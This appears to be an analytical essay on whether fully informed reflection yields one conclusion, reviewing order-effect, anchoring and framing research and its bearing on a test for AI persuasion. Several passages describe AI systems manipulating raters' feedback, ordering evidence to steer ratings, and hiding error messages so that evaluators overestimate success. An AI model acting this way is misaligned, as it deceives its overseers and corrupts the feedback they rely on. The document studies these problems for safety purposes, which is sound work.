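# Whether reflection on the same evidence has a single endpoint: order effects, framing and the standard for AI persuasion

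## Why the same evidence might not lead to one informed conclusion

Judgment is path dependent when a person or a computer model reaches different conclusions from the same evidence because the order, the wording or the starting point was different. Psychologists study this as a feature of ordinary thinking. Philosophers encounter it when they ask what someone would believe or value after ideal reflection, and whether that question has a single answer. It also matters to AI developers, who need to distinguish systems that inform their users from systems that manipulate them. One natural way to do this assumes that a fully informed person would reach one particular conclusion.

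For example, a developer might train a language model partly on ratings from human evaluators. One evaluator reads the model's plan for spending a town's flood-defence budget and gives it 5 out of 10. The model then explains why the wall goes upstream and what the cheaper design would have left exposed, and she raises her rating to 6.

The training process rewards the higher rating whatever produced it. *REALab* (2020), a paper on agents that can interfere with their own feedback, treats this as a general problem, since the system under evaluation can influence any mechanism for giving feedback. Users may come to approve of actions that they would have rejected at the start. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term "feedback tampering" for cases where an agent influences how people train or update its reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception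 when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reserves that term for deep and lasting changes, such as changes in a user's values, and uses "feedback gaming" for cases where the system gets a good rating without benefiting the user. Either may have happened to the evaluator in the example, or she may have learned something about flood walls.

### The informed-conclusion test

The informed-conclusion test is one proposal for telling these cases apart. Under this test, an AI's influence on a judgment is legitimate if it moves the person toward what she would conclude if fully informed.

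Most definitions in the literature concern how a person is persuaded and don't address which conclusion she should reach. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as influence that subverts a person's reasoning, whereas rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands her scrutiny. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, draw a similar distinction, following earlier philosophical work. After rational persuasion, a person understands how and why her beliefs changed, so she authentically endorses the new ones. They also concede that there may be no clear line between the two kinds of influence when somebody selects facts to support a case. Every sentence in the model's explanation of the flood plan could be true and relevant, and the explanation could still persuade only because of what it omits.

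The informed-conclusion test addresses selective truth-telling by supplying the missing facts and checking what the evaluator then concludes. Lawmakers have proposed a similar test. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) quotes a draft amendment to the European Union's AI Act, adopted by the European Parliament in 2023, that prohibited certain manipulative techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and so lead her to a harmful decision she would not otherwise have made. There is no settled alternative either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

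A model could pass the test by flattering the evaluator into the rating that full information would have produced. Adding a condition on the process could fix this. The more important problem here is that full information might not lead to a single rating, because the evaluator's conclusion may depend on how the evidence is ordered and framed. No condition on the model's honesty removes this problem.

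### Paths and endpoints

Write *E* for the whole body of relevant facts and arguments, and *J(E)* for the judgment that a fully informed evaluator would reach. An explanation that moves her rating from *a* to *b* passes the test when *b* is closer to *J(E)* than *a* was:

|*b* − *J(E)*| < |*a* − *J(E)*|

This requires *J* to be a function of the evidence, with one value for each body of evidence. But nobody takes in a body of evidence all at once. An evaluator hears the items in a particular order and wording, and she starts with some opinion. The order, wording and starting opinion together form a *path*, *p*. A real evaluator's judgment is a function *f(p)* of the path, and many paths carry the same evidence. Ten items can come in 3,628,800 orders. If each item has two possible wordings, there are 1,024 times as many paths, even with the starting opinion fixed. *J(E)* exists only if *f*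 has the same value on all the relevant paths that carry *E*.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, an essay on how history matters in politics and economics, calls a process "phat-dependent" (an anagram of "path") when its outcome depends on which events occurred but not on their order. The ideal evaluator would be phat-dependent with respect to evidence, and its conclusions would also not depend on wording or starting point.

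The phrase "if she were fully informed" is shorthand for an *idealization procedure*. This is a specified way of improving a judgment, for instance by adding information, time or consistency, whose result is then given authority. An *admissible path* is one that the procedure allows and that contains nothing that counts as an error. Real evaluators get tired and misread things, and it would be unfair to hold paths with such errors against the procedure. An *endpoint* is the judgment at which the procedure stops. If every admissible path reaches the same endpoint, that endpoint is *canonical*. If not, the procedure leaves a *range of endpoints*, which contains every judgment that some admissible path reaches.

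Suppose the evaluator considers two arguments about the flood plan. Argument A is that the plan protects more homes for the money than any rival. Argument B is that it sends the water onto farmland downstream, whose owners had no say. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that she would settle on 7 if she heard A and then B, and on 4 if she heard B and then A, and that neither path contains an error. There are then two possible endpoints, and neither is canonical. Her actual move from 5 to 6 took her closer to 7 and further from 4, so the model both passed and failed the test. The test still works for a move from 2 to 3, which would have brought her closer to both endpoints, but it gives no clear result for moves between 4 and 7.

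The problem is worse when the persuader chooses the order. A model aiming for a high rating can present all the evidence, A first and then B, and the fully informed evaluator will settle on a 7. A model aiming for a low rating can present the same material in reverse. Neither model has hidden anything from her, and either rating can be defended as her fully informed view.

Adding an opponent does not obviously help. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposes that two AI agents argue against each other in front of a human judge, but raises the concern that a single debate explores only one path through the possible arguments. If the first agent opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the second may be unable to change the judge's mind, because people tend to weigh arguments by their prior beliefs instead of by logic.

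### Does a difference between paths always involve a mistake?

A defender of the test can reply that the 7 and the 4 cannot both come from error-free reasoning. Some path dependence is plainly a mistake. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly describes a reasoner who, once convinced of a hypothesis, infers that any evidence against it must be misleading and dismisses that evidence. If two equally reliable authorities contradict each other, this reasoner ends up agreeing with whichever he consulted first, even if he went there first only because the office was nearer. Kelly finds it implausible that the order of two visits could settle what it is reasonable to believe. He assumes a Commutativity of Evidence Principle: so far as reasonable belief depends on total evidence, the order in which the evidence arrived makes no difference. Any sensible idealization procedure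 would exclude this reasoner's path.

Kelly's next case is harder to exclude. Cebes, a character in Plato's dialogue on the soul, doubts that human souls are immortal, and Socrates offers him an argument that they are. Because Cebes doubts the conclusion, he examines the argument with unusual care and finds a subtle equivocation in it. If he had been neutral, he would have missed the flaw and changed his mind. His earlier belief explains why he looked so hard, but he rejects the argument because of the flaw, which is real. Kelly regards this as perfectly legitimate.

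People with the same evidence can also reach different conclusions because they consider different explanations for it. Kelly imagines two people who learn that a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour. The one who already believes the death penalty deters murder accepts that explanation and stops there. The sceptic looks for another explanation and may find a good one. How far the figures support deterrence depends on which rival explanations a person knows of, so a sceptic who finds a good one is right to be less persuaded.

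In the flood plan example, an evaluator who hears A first warms to the plan, becomes suspicious of B, and finds a real weakness in it. Had she heard B first, she would have found a real weakness in A. She makes no identifiable reasoning error in either case. One can preserve the commutativity principle by counting each weakness she finds as new evidence, so that her total evidence differs between the two cases. But which weaknesses she knows about still depends on what she heard first.

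The defender's best answer is probably that this evaluator is not yet fully informed, and that with enough time she would find both weaknesses on either path. This may be right, but it depends on how the difference arose and whether it would persist after further reflection.

### Sequence, starting value and wording

In the example so far, the judgments differ because the items came in a different order. An *order effect* is a difference in judgment that comes only from the order of the items. It is a *primacy effect* if the earliest items have extra influence and a *recency effect* if the latest do.

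*Anchoring* is the pull of an initial value on a later estimate, even when that value carries no information. If the rating form shows a stray 9 before the evaluator has read anything, her own score may drift toward it. An anchor like this is easy to rule out as a legitimate influence, but a starting opinion is not, because everyone needs some prior view of which sources to trust. *Change my view*, a philosophical paper on persuasion, points out that two fully rational Bayesians (people who revise their degrees of belief by the rules of probability) can update on identical data and move further apart, because their background beliefs, such as how reliable a source is, determine what the data mean to each of them. A glowing report from the engineers will reassure an evaluator who trusts them, but it may look like a warning to one who suspects them of overselling.

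If a model has been talking to an evaluator for a month, it has influenced her current beliefs, and using them as the starting point for reflection includes that influence. Somebody has to choose which beliefs she should start from, and different starting points may lead to different endpoints.

Wording is the last reason the same evidence might lead to different conclusions. "Protects 900 of the 1,000 homes" and "leaves 100 of the 1,000 homes to flood" report the same facts. A difference in judgment caused by such a change in description is called a *framing effect*. Adding information does not correct it as it would an omission, because no fact is missing. Even if the evaluator gets both descriptions, one has to come first, and that order could affect the judgment.

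A conversational AI has some control over the order, anchors and wording a user encounters. Jones and Bergen observe that it can hold information back until it knows how to present it effectively, and that it can shape which options a user seems to have and how they are framed. How strongly these factors affect actual people is an empirical question, but the test has a problem in principle if even one of them can still make a difference after idealization.

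### Differences that fade and differences that last

Suppose the evaluator keeps thinking after hearing both arguments. Her two possible ratings, 7 and 4, might move to 6 and 5 after a week and converge after a month, or they might stay where they are.

Page's framework separates these outcomes. He describes a process as a series of outcomes in which a rule *G* takes the history *h* up to a given time and produces the next outcome, or the probabilities for it:

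*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *G*<sub>*t*</sub>(*h*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Page calls a process *outcome-dependent* if what happens at a given time varies with what happened earlier or with the time itself. It is *equilibrium-dependent* if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on the past. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the reverse. In one of Page's examples, men in early Stuart England took turns in elected office, so who held a seat in a given year depended on who had held it before. Over the long run, however, each eligible man held it about equally often, whatever the early sequence.

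In judgment, path dependence *fades* if the gap between two paths shrinks to nothing as reflection continues, and *lasts* if it does not. The test can still work if path dependence fades, provided that the procedure runs for long enough. If it stops after an hour, differences that would have disappeared within a year will be treated as separate endpoints. In practice, a training process records the rating the evaluator gives on the day, so a gap that would have closed in a month still affects training.

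Any difference caused by the two weaknesses in the flood arguments seems likely to fade if the evaluator keeps searching on both sides, and likely to last if her first verdict decides what she reads next and which experts she believes. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* reports that even an infinite, growing stream of shared evidence does not guarantee that two ideally rational agents will avoid polarization. This result doesn't show how often polarization happens, and it concerns two agents with different opinions, not one agent on two paths. Still, it means we can't assume that good reasoning and more evidence will eventually remove every difference.

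### Where accuracy can take over

For many judgments none of this matters much, because we can check them against the truth instead of an informed conclusion. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses an agent that installs software while a human evaluator sees only a log of its output. By hiding error messages, the agent can lead her to systematically overestimate how well it did, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. We can find her mistake by checking whether the software was installed, without working out what she would think after ideal reflection. Likewise, the debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) concern statements whose truth the experimenters know, and judges see each debate in both orders. If the order changes a verdict, the experimenters can tell which of the two verdicts is wrong.

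The next class of questions has true answers that nobody can readily check. Jones and Bergen give the example of whether minimum wages increase inflation. If reflection on the same evidence can lead to two incompatible conclusions, at least one of them is false, but an evaluator may be unable to tell which.

The flood plan also raises a different kind of question, about how much a flooded farm should count against a flooded house. Some philosophers think the answer is independent of anyone's attitudes, which would put it among the uncheckable facts. Others hold that what is valuable for a person is simply what she would value after the right kind of idealization. On their view, no independent fact makes an endpoint accurate, so if reflection could reach two endpoints, each would be its own standard and the evidence could not settle which to use. The informed-conclusion test is least secure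 for questions like this one, which are also where it is most needed.

People who want AI systems to act on idealized human values have noticed that reflection might not have a single endpoint. Eliezer Yudkowsky made one such proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum's page for it, he wrote that where a person's extrapolated wishes have "multiple attractors" (several states in which they might settle), the AI should keep acceptable options open and not try to decide itself.

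It is easier to show that an idealization procedure has no canonical endpoint than to show that it has one, because two admissible paths with different endpoints are enough to refute the claim, whereas a proof has to cover every path. A defender can always respond by ruling one of the two paths inadmissible, and sometimes that is right, as with Kelly's dogmatist. But the grounds for excluding a path have to be independent of where it led. Otherwise the procedure has a single endpoint only because somebody chose it in advance. Uniqueness also isn't worth much by itself. A rule that evaluators must read all arguments in alphabetical order would produce exactly one endpoint, but nobody would think that endpoint had any special authority.

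The phrase "what she would conclude if fully informed" picks out a single judgment only if some procedure that deserves authority leads to a single endpoint. One candidate is reflective equilibrium, which many moral philosophers favour and in which a person adjusts particular judgments and general principles to each other until they fit. If no such procedure has a single endpoint, anyone who wants to measure an AI's persuasion by this standard has to say what to use instead.

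## Order effects and anchoring in human judgment

The evaluator in the flood example settled on 7 or 4 depending on which argument she heard first. Those numbers were invented, but psychologists have run many similar experiments, giving two groups the same evidence in opposite orders. The groups often reach different judgments. The direction of the difference is harder to predict, since early items count for more in some experiments and late items in others.

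The best-known attempt to predict order effects is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992).

### The belief-adjustment model

Write *S*<sub>*k*</sub> for a person's belief in a hypothesis after *k* items of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Write *s*<sub>*k*</sub> for the strength of the *k*th item, from −1 (entirely against) to +1 (entirely for). The new belief is the old belief plus the strength of the item multiplied by a weight *w*:

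*S*<sub>*k*</sub> = *S*<sub>*k*−1</sub> + *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*s*<sub>*k*</sub>

In the evaluation form of the model, each item counts for or against the hypothesis. The weight is the old belief for negative items and one minus the old belief for positive ones. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes this as a contrast or surprise effect. A negative item lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and a positive item raises a strong belief less.

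Suppose a juror starts with a belief of 0.5 and hears one item of strength +0.4 and one of −0.4. If the positive item comes first, it has a weight of 0.5 and raises her belief to 0.7. The negative item then has a weight of 0.7 and lowers her belief by 0.28, to 0.42. If the negative item comes first, her belief falls to 0.3, and the positive item, now with a weight of 0.7, raises it to 0.58. In both cases she ends up leaning toward the item she heard last.

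For any positive item of strength *p* and negative item of strength −*n*, the final beliefs from the two orders differ by exactly *p* × *n*, whatever the starting belief, which in the example is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The order effect is therefore almost zero when both items are weak and large when both are strong. Hogarth and Einhorn also let people differ in their sensitivity to negative and positive evidence, with multipliers *α* and *β* on the weights, which makes the gap *αβpn*. Halving both multipliers cuts the gap to a quarter.

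The order effect disappears if the items are all positive or all negative. Each positive item of strength *p* multiplies the remaining doubt, 1 − *S*, by 1 − *p*, and a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) makes this prediction for auditors.

The calculation assumes that people revise their belief after each item, but whether they do depends on the task. For a short series of items, the model predicts recency if people have to report a judgment after every item. If they report only at the end and the items are simple, it predicts primacy, because the first item sets the starting point and people combine the rest into a single adjustment. If the items are complex, it predicts recency even when people report only at the end. Qiao and Lagnado explain in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* that keeping everything in mind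 until the end is demanding, so Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to fall back on revising as they go. For long series, Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy, because a belief that already rests on many items responds less to one more.

These conditions give the model a prediction for most experiments, but the model is hard to refute because it isn't always clear which conditions apply. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, a study of risky choices in a balloon-inflating game, notes that its participants could have encoded the evidence in more than one way and switched between revising at each step and judging the series as a whole.

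### Recency, and whether training removes it

Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000), in *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, had 140 students play the commander of a naval ship deciding whether an approaching aircraft is friendly. The students learned whether the aircraft was on a commercial route and how it responded to a warning, and they rated their belief from 0 to 100 after each item. Before any training, when one item was favourable and the other unfavourable, the average final belief was 41.9 if the favourable item came first and 50.8 if it came last. In the belief-adjustment model, two items with a strength of about 0.3 each would produce a gap of this size.

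The students then completed four blocks of 36 practice trials, in which they could find out what each aircraft really was. The recency effect remained after the first block but had disappeared by the third. In two of the three groups, students also reacted significantly less to individual items as they practised, which should shrink the gap according to the formula above. Wang and colleagues attributed both changes to growing confidence.

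Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993), in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, used a different kind of training, meant to ensure that people understood the task as completely as possible and could assess the evidence well, but significant recency effects remained. The two results are compatible if repeated feedback can remove recency where explanation cannot, although experience has not removed it in every experiment with a similar task. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, found that the order of information affected experienced tax professionals but not inexperienced ones.

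The training that Tubbs and colleagues gave people resembles a simple idealization procedure, so their result matters for the informed-conclusion test. The training improved people's grasp of the question and the evidence, but the order of the items still affected their answers.

Their experiments also contradict one of the model's predictions. The size of the recency effect depended mainly on how far apart the two items were in subjective value, whether or not they pointed in the same direction. In the evaluation form of the model, two favourable items should produce no order effect, however unequal they are. An averaging rule would fit this finding better. If each item moves a person's estimate a fixed fraction *w* of the way toward the item's own value, the final estimates from the two orders differ by *w*² times the difference between the items' values, even if both items are favourable.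 Hogarth and Einhorn's second form of the model, for estimation tasks, works along these lines, but predicting the order effect then requires knowing in advance which form people will use.

### When judging only at the end makes a difference

Qiao and Lagnado note that in England the defendant may speak last before the verdict, whereas in American federal trials the prosecution gets a closing rebuttal. Earlier experiments on mock jurors and investigators don't help much in choosing between these rules, because some found primacy effects and others found recency effects.

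Qiao and Lagnado suspected that the difference came from how experimenters had asked for judgments. They gave 159 people a criminal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whose conviction for killing her two baby sons was later overturned. Everyone read four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, finishing one side's evidence before starting the other's. One group judged the probability of guilt after every item, and the other judged it only after each side's full set.

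Among the people who judged item by item, the average final probability of guilt was 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence came last. Their verdicts also depended on the order. The people who judged each set as a whole showed no significant order effect. If the case counts as complex, this result also contradicts the belief-adjustment model, which would predict recency in both groups. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who judge a whole set build a single story to explain it, and that this story depends little on the order of the evidence. They also acknowledge that the case may have been too simple to test the prediction properly.

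In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first set item by item and the second set as a whole. The average final probability was 0.61 with the prosecution last and 0.55 with the defence last. The difference was not significant, though a sample of this size could easily miss a small effect. Late evidence seems to have its extra influence mainly when people judge it piece by piece.

Participants also rated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. Qiao and Lagnado used these ratings to calculate what Bayes' rule implied each person should believe. The people who judged item by item stayed close to the calculated values at every stage, but the two orders still led to final judgments 19 percentage points apart. Bayes' rule gives the same result in either order if the starting belief and the ratings are the same. The order therefore probably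 affected the ratings themselves, although small departures from the rule at each step could also have added up. Checking each step of a person's reasoning against her own ratings would not have revealed the effect of order.

In the second experiment, people's own ratings implied a final probability of 0.70 when the prosecution came first and 0.49 when the defence did, which would have been a large primacy effect. The probabilities they reported were 0.55 and 0.61, respectively. They had moved further toward the later evidence than their ratings justified, which roughly cancelled the primacy effect. This extra movement was significant when the defence came last. Different orders of evidence can therefore lead to about the same judgment because one distortion offsets another.

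An AI developer collecting ratings faces the same design choice. Asking an evaluator for a score after each argument may produce a recency effect that would not appear if she gave one score at the end.

### Primacy in learning about causes

Experiments on causal learning use longer series of simpler items. In *Primacy in causal strength judgments*, Dennis and Ahn showed 17 students records of whether each of 40 patients had eaten an exotic plant and whether the patient had a certain reaction. The students saw the records one at a time. In one order, most records in the first half suggested that the plant caused the reaction, and most in the second half suggested that the plant prevented it. The other order reversed the halves. Across all 40 records, eating the plant was unrelated to having the reaction.

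The students rated the plant's effect on a scale from −100 (strongly inhibits) to 100 (strongly causes). The average was 17.05 when the evidence for causation came first and −3.04 when it came last. To check whether people had stopped paying attention, Dennis and Ahn repeated the experiment with 62 students and offered half of them five dollars for accurate answers. The averages were 12.21 and −6.75, and the reward made no difference. The effect also remained when the number of records was doubled to 80, with averages of 17.67 and −5.50. When the two kinds of record were evenly mixed, the same students gave an average of 2.61, close to the correct answer of zero, so they were able to learn the relationship.

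Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy when people see a long series of simple items and make one judgment at the end, so these results fit their model. The results are a problem for the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard theory of associative learning in which surprising events change an association more than expected ones do. When Dennis and Ahn ran that model on their own sequences, it produced recency in nearly every case.

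However, length doesn't explain the whole pattern. Dennis and Ahn cite an earlier experiment that found recency with 160 records and another that found primacy with 28, the opposite of what one would expect if long series favoured primacy. The longer experiment also involved several possible causes at once, so complexity may have been the reason, but Dennis and Ahn leave the conflict unresolved.

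People outside the laboratory usually learn about causes over days or weeks. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, had participants judge whether a medicine worsened a side effect from 24 events, which came either in quick succession or spread over many days on their phones. The relationship between the medicine and the side effect got stronger or weaker halfway through. Neither version produced a primacy effect. The quick version produced no significant order effect, while the slow one produced recency on four of five measures, with differences of 0.33 to 0.52 standard deviations. The difference between the two versions was not significant in the main analysis, so the study does not establish that spreading evidence out causes recency.

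Giving more weight to recent events can also be good reasoning. If a medicine is losing its effect, last week's experience predicts tomorrow's better than last month's does. Because the dates are part of the evidence, an evaluator who knew them should reach the same conclusion whichever record she read first, so this weighting would not be path dependence. But it doesn't explain all of Rottman and Zhang's results, since they found the largest recency effect on the question that explicitly told people to consider all 24 events equally.

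*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* notes that order effects are largely established, but the factors that determine whether primacy or recency occurs are not. Both effects appear even in judgments about sensory evidence, and Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2020) propose a single framework to explain them.

### How an early impression changes later evidence

The belief-adjustment model gives each item of evidence a fixed strength. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007) questioned this assumption in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* by measuring how people interpret evidence as they receive it. In three experiments, they either created a favourable or unfavourable first impression of something or measured the impression people had formed for themselves, then asked people to rate further information about it. In all three, people rated the later information in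 line with their first impression.

Distortion works against the contrast effect. In the belief-adjustment model, a negative item lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, but somebody who already likes an option sees the item as less negative. Suppose the juror from the earlier example discounts evidence that conflicts with her first impression, so that the second item has a strength of only 0.1 instead of 0.4. She now ends at 0.63 if the positive item comes first and at 0.37 if the negative one does, so the recency effect has become a primacy effect. With these starting numbers, this switch happens when the second item loses more than about 29% of its strength.

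The practical effects of order can be large. Bond and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people with no previous attachment to either of two brands read about their features one by one, then chose between them. The experimenters varied the order of the features to put one brand or the other ahead at the start, and roughly 70% of people chose the early leader.

Distortion is also harder to exclude from an idealization procedure than an error of weighting, because an evaluator who distorts the evidence may still combine her assessments well and have an explanation for each of them. Sometimes an early opinion helps her see a real flaw, as in Kelly's example of Cebes. In the brand experiment, though, the order of the features changed people's judgments, and it is hard to see why either order would have helped them discover something true.

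### Anchoring

The starting point for a judgment, or anchor, can also affect the result, even if it contains no evidence. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for people who had seen the 10 and 45 for people who had seen the 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

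Anchoring has held up well in replications. In 2014, Richard Klein and many colleagues published the Many Labs project, which included four anchoring questions in a study of more than 6,000 people across 36 samples. All four effects were larger than in the original research, and each exceeded one standard deviation, whereas the primacy effects in Dennis and Ahn's experiments were between 0.52 and 0.75. But the Many Labs questions were about quantities that most people know only roughly, such as the height of Mount Everest, and there is no reason to expect effects this large where people have good evidence of their own.

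Anchoring has two main explanations. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but not far enough. Somebody who has seen the 65 decides that it is too high and moves down only until she reaches a number that seems plausible. The other explanation is selective recall: considering whether the answer might be 65 brings to mind facts that make a high number seem likely, and she bases her estimate on those facts. Bond and colleagues described an emerging consensus in favour of selective recall, but noted that researchers still disagreed about how much people adjust.

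The explanations suggest different remedies. If people stop adjusting too soon, more time and effort should help. If the anchor has determined which facts they remember, further thought may only produce more facts of the same kind unless they have some reason to look for others. Starting opinions may affect recall in a similar way. According to research that Bond and colleagues cite, people more easily recall reasons for the side they already favour.

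Anchors can be arbitrary or informative. A number from a wheel has nothing to do with the United Nations, so any influence it has is an error. The asking price of a house may reflect something the seller knows about it, so a buyer who ignored it might be throwing away evidence. Most anchors outside the laboratory are, like the asking price, partly informative. Opening offers in negotiations affect counter-offers and final prices. This may be partly reasonable, but Bond and colleagues report that it happens even when the initial values are known to be unreliable. Participants in an experiment may also take the experimenter's question as a hint, which makes it less clear how much of an anchoring effect is a mistake.

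One way to tell the cases apart is to ask how the number was produced and whether different facts would have changed it. The wheel would have stopped at 65 regardless of which countries belonged to the United Nations. An AI system's suggested rating for the flood plan might depend on the plan's quality or on what the system was trained to promote, and the evaluator usually can't tell which.

Even the influence of an arbitrary anchor can be partly defended. Falk Lieder and colleagues argued in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018) that thinking takes time, so it can be sensible to stop before the anchor's influence has completely gone. Suppose a person would estimate 33 if she fully considered what she knows. Each step of thought halves her remaining distance from 33, and a step is worth taking only if it improves her estimate by at least 3 points. If she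 starts at 65, she moves to 49, 41 and 37, then stops because the next step would gain her only 2 points. If she starts at 10, she stops at about 27. She has used her time well in both cases, but her estimates are about 10 points apart.

The finding that payment did not reduce anchoring counts against this explanation, since a reward for accuracy should make further steps worthwhile, though the reward may have been too small, or people may not have known that they had further to go. Even if the explanation is right, it justifies only the decision to stop and gives no special authority to either estimate. If steps took no time or effort, both estimates would converge on 33, so an idealization procedure with unlimited time would remove this kind of path dependence, provided that the person's later thoughts moved her toward the same number from both sides. Selective recall gives some reason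 to doubt that they would.

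## Framing, and whether expertise or reflection removes such effects

An evaluator can cover up an irrelevant number that might anchor her judgment, but she has to read the facts in some wording. The best-known example of a framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease, which experts expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 students read about the programmes in terms of lives saved, and another group read about them in terms of deaths.

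| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | A: 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | B: 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will (28%) |
| Deaths | C: 400 people will die (22%) | D: 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. On average, 200 people survive under either programme. Either choice can be reasonable, depending on how much a person dislikes risk. But most students who read one wording chose the certain option, and most who read the other chose the gamble. No student contradicted herself, because each saw only one version, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other wording. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald,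 Graves and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers have often replicated the result.

### Do the two wordings carry the same evidence?

Many psychologists regard this pattern as irrational because the two descriptions are logically equivalent. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that it is irrational only if the descriptions are also *information equivalent*, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which description the speaker used. If she can infer something relevant, the wording is itself evidence, and people who heard different wordings have different evidence.

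People rate minced beef more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an explanation in which people assume that a speaker mentions leanness when beef is leaner than usual and fat when it is fattier than usual.

Likewise, a difference in how the flood plan is worded could justify a large difference in judgment. Suppose an engineer writes "protects 900 of the 1,000 homes" for 80% of the plans that are better than usual and 40% of those that are worse, and otherwise writes "leaves 100 of the 1,000 homes to flood". An evaluator who knows this and starts with even odds should put the probability of a better-than-usual plan at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, after the first description, and at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%, after the second.

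Whether this inference is sound depends on how the speaker chose the words. If a computer picked them at random, or if a model trained for high ratings describes every plan with "protects", the wording carries no information about the plan and the evaluator should stay at 50%. Experimenters usually assign the wording at random, but participants may not know this, so their inference can be reasonable but wrong. A fully informed evaluator would know how the words were chosen and could discount them if necessary, so information leakage is not a serious problem for the informed-conclusion test.

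Leong (2017) contrasts information leakage with two less charitable explanations of framing. One is that "lean" has more pleasant associations than "fat". The other is that people who read "lean" retrieve favourable evidence before unfavourable evidence and end up with more of it, much as an anchor may affect which facts people recall. Neither the associations nor the order of retrieval depends on the quality of the meat.

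The two versions of the disease problem might also differ in meaning. David Mandel has argued that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The certain option would then be better in the first version than in the second, and it would make sense to choose differently.

### Framing that brings out different reasons

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects on other grounds. He is interested in people who know that two descriptions refer to the same thing and still value it differently under each. In Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*, the Greek fleet cannot sail to Troy unless Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering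 his daughter are the same act. If *F*<sub>1</sub>(*o*) and *F*<sub>2</sub>(*o*) are two ways of framing an outcome *o*, and *A* is the alternative, his preferences are:

*F*<sub>1</sub>(*o*) ≻ *A* ≻ *F*<sub>2</sub>(*o*)

Bermúdez thinks preferences like this can be rational, because each description draws attention to different reasons and a person facing a complicated decision should be sensitive to all of them. He contrasts this with the classic experiments, where people typically retract their preferences when somebody points out that the options are the same. Agamemnon has no such reason to retract his, since his duty to the fleet and his daughter's life both matter.

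This explains why Agamemnon is torn, but not what he should do. Even with both descriptions in mind, he still has to weigh one set of reasons against the other, and he can't learn how from either description. Similarly, "protecting the town" and "sacrificing the farms" describe the same flood plan, and each draws attention to something the other leaves out. An evaluator who has read only one description may be overlooking a real reason. If she has read both, she still faces a conflict between values, which doesn't depend on how the plan is described.

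A framing effect is an error if the wording gives a person no relevant information and doesn't remind her of a reason she had overlooked. An evaluator makes this error if she rates the flood plan more highly because a computer happened to print "protects". If she takes the word as a sign of what an honest engineer thinks, she is responding to evidence. A description that makes her think about the farms gives her a real reason to respond to, although her judgment may still be one-sided.

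### Experiments with professional philosophers

Defenders of idealization can accept that ordinary people make such errors and still expect a better-informed, more careful judge to avoid them. Researchers can't test an ideal judge, but they can test professional philosophers, who have years of training in argument and many of whom already know the standard moral dilemmas. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities.

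Some of the dilemmas were versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a person in front of the boxcar. Participants judged both cases, some starting with Switch and others with Push.

People who saw Push first were more likely to rate the two actions as equally good or bad. Among philosophers, 73% did so if Push came first and 54% if Switch came first. The figures were 71% and 55% for other academics, and 68% and 53% for non-academics. For the 91 participants who had a doctorate in philosophy and specialised in ethics or claimed competence in it, the figures were 75% and 50%. Most people disapprove of pushing, and those who had just said so tended to judge Switch more harshly. Approving of Switch first did much less to make people approve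 of Push.

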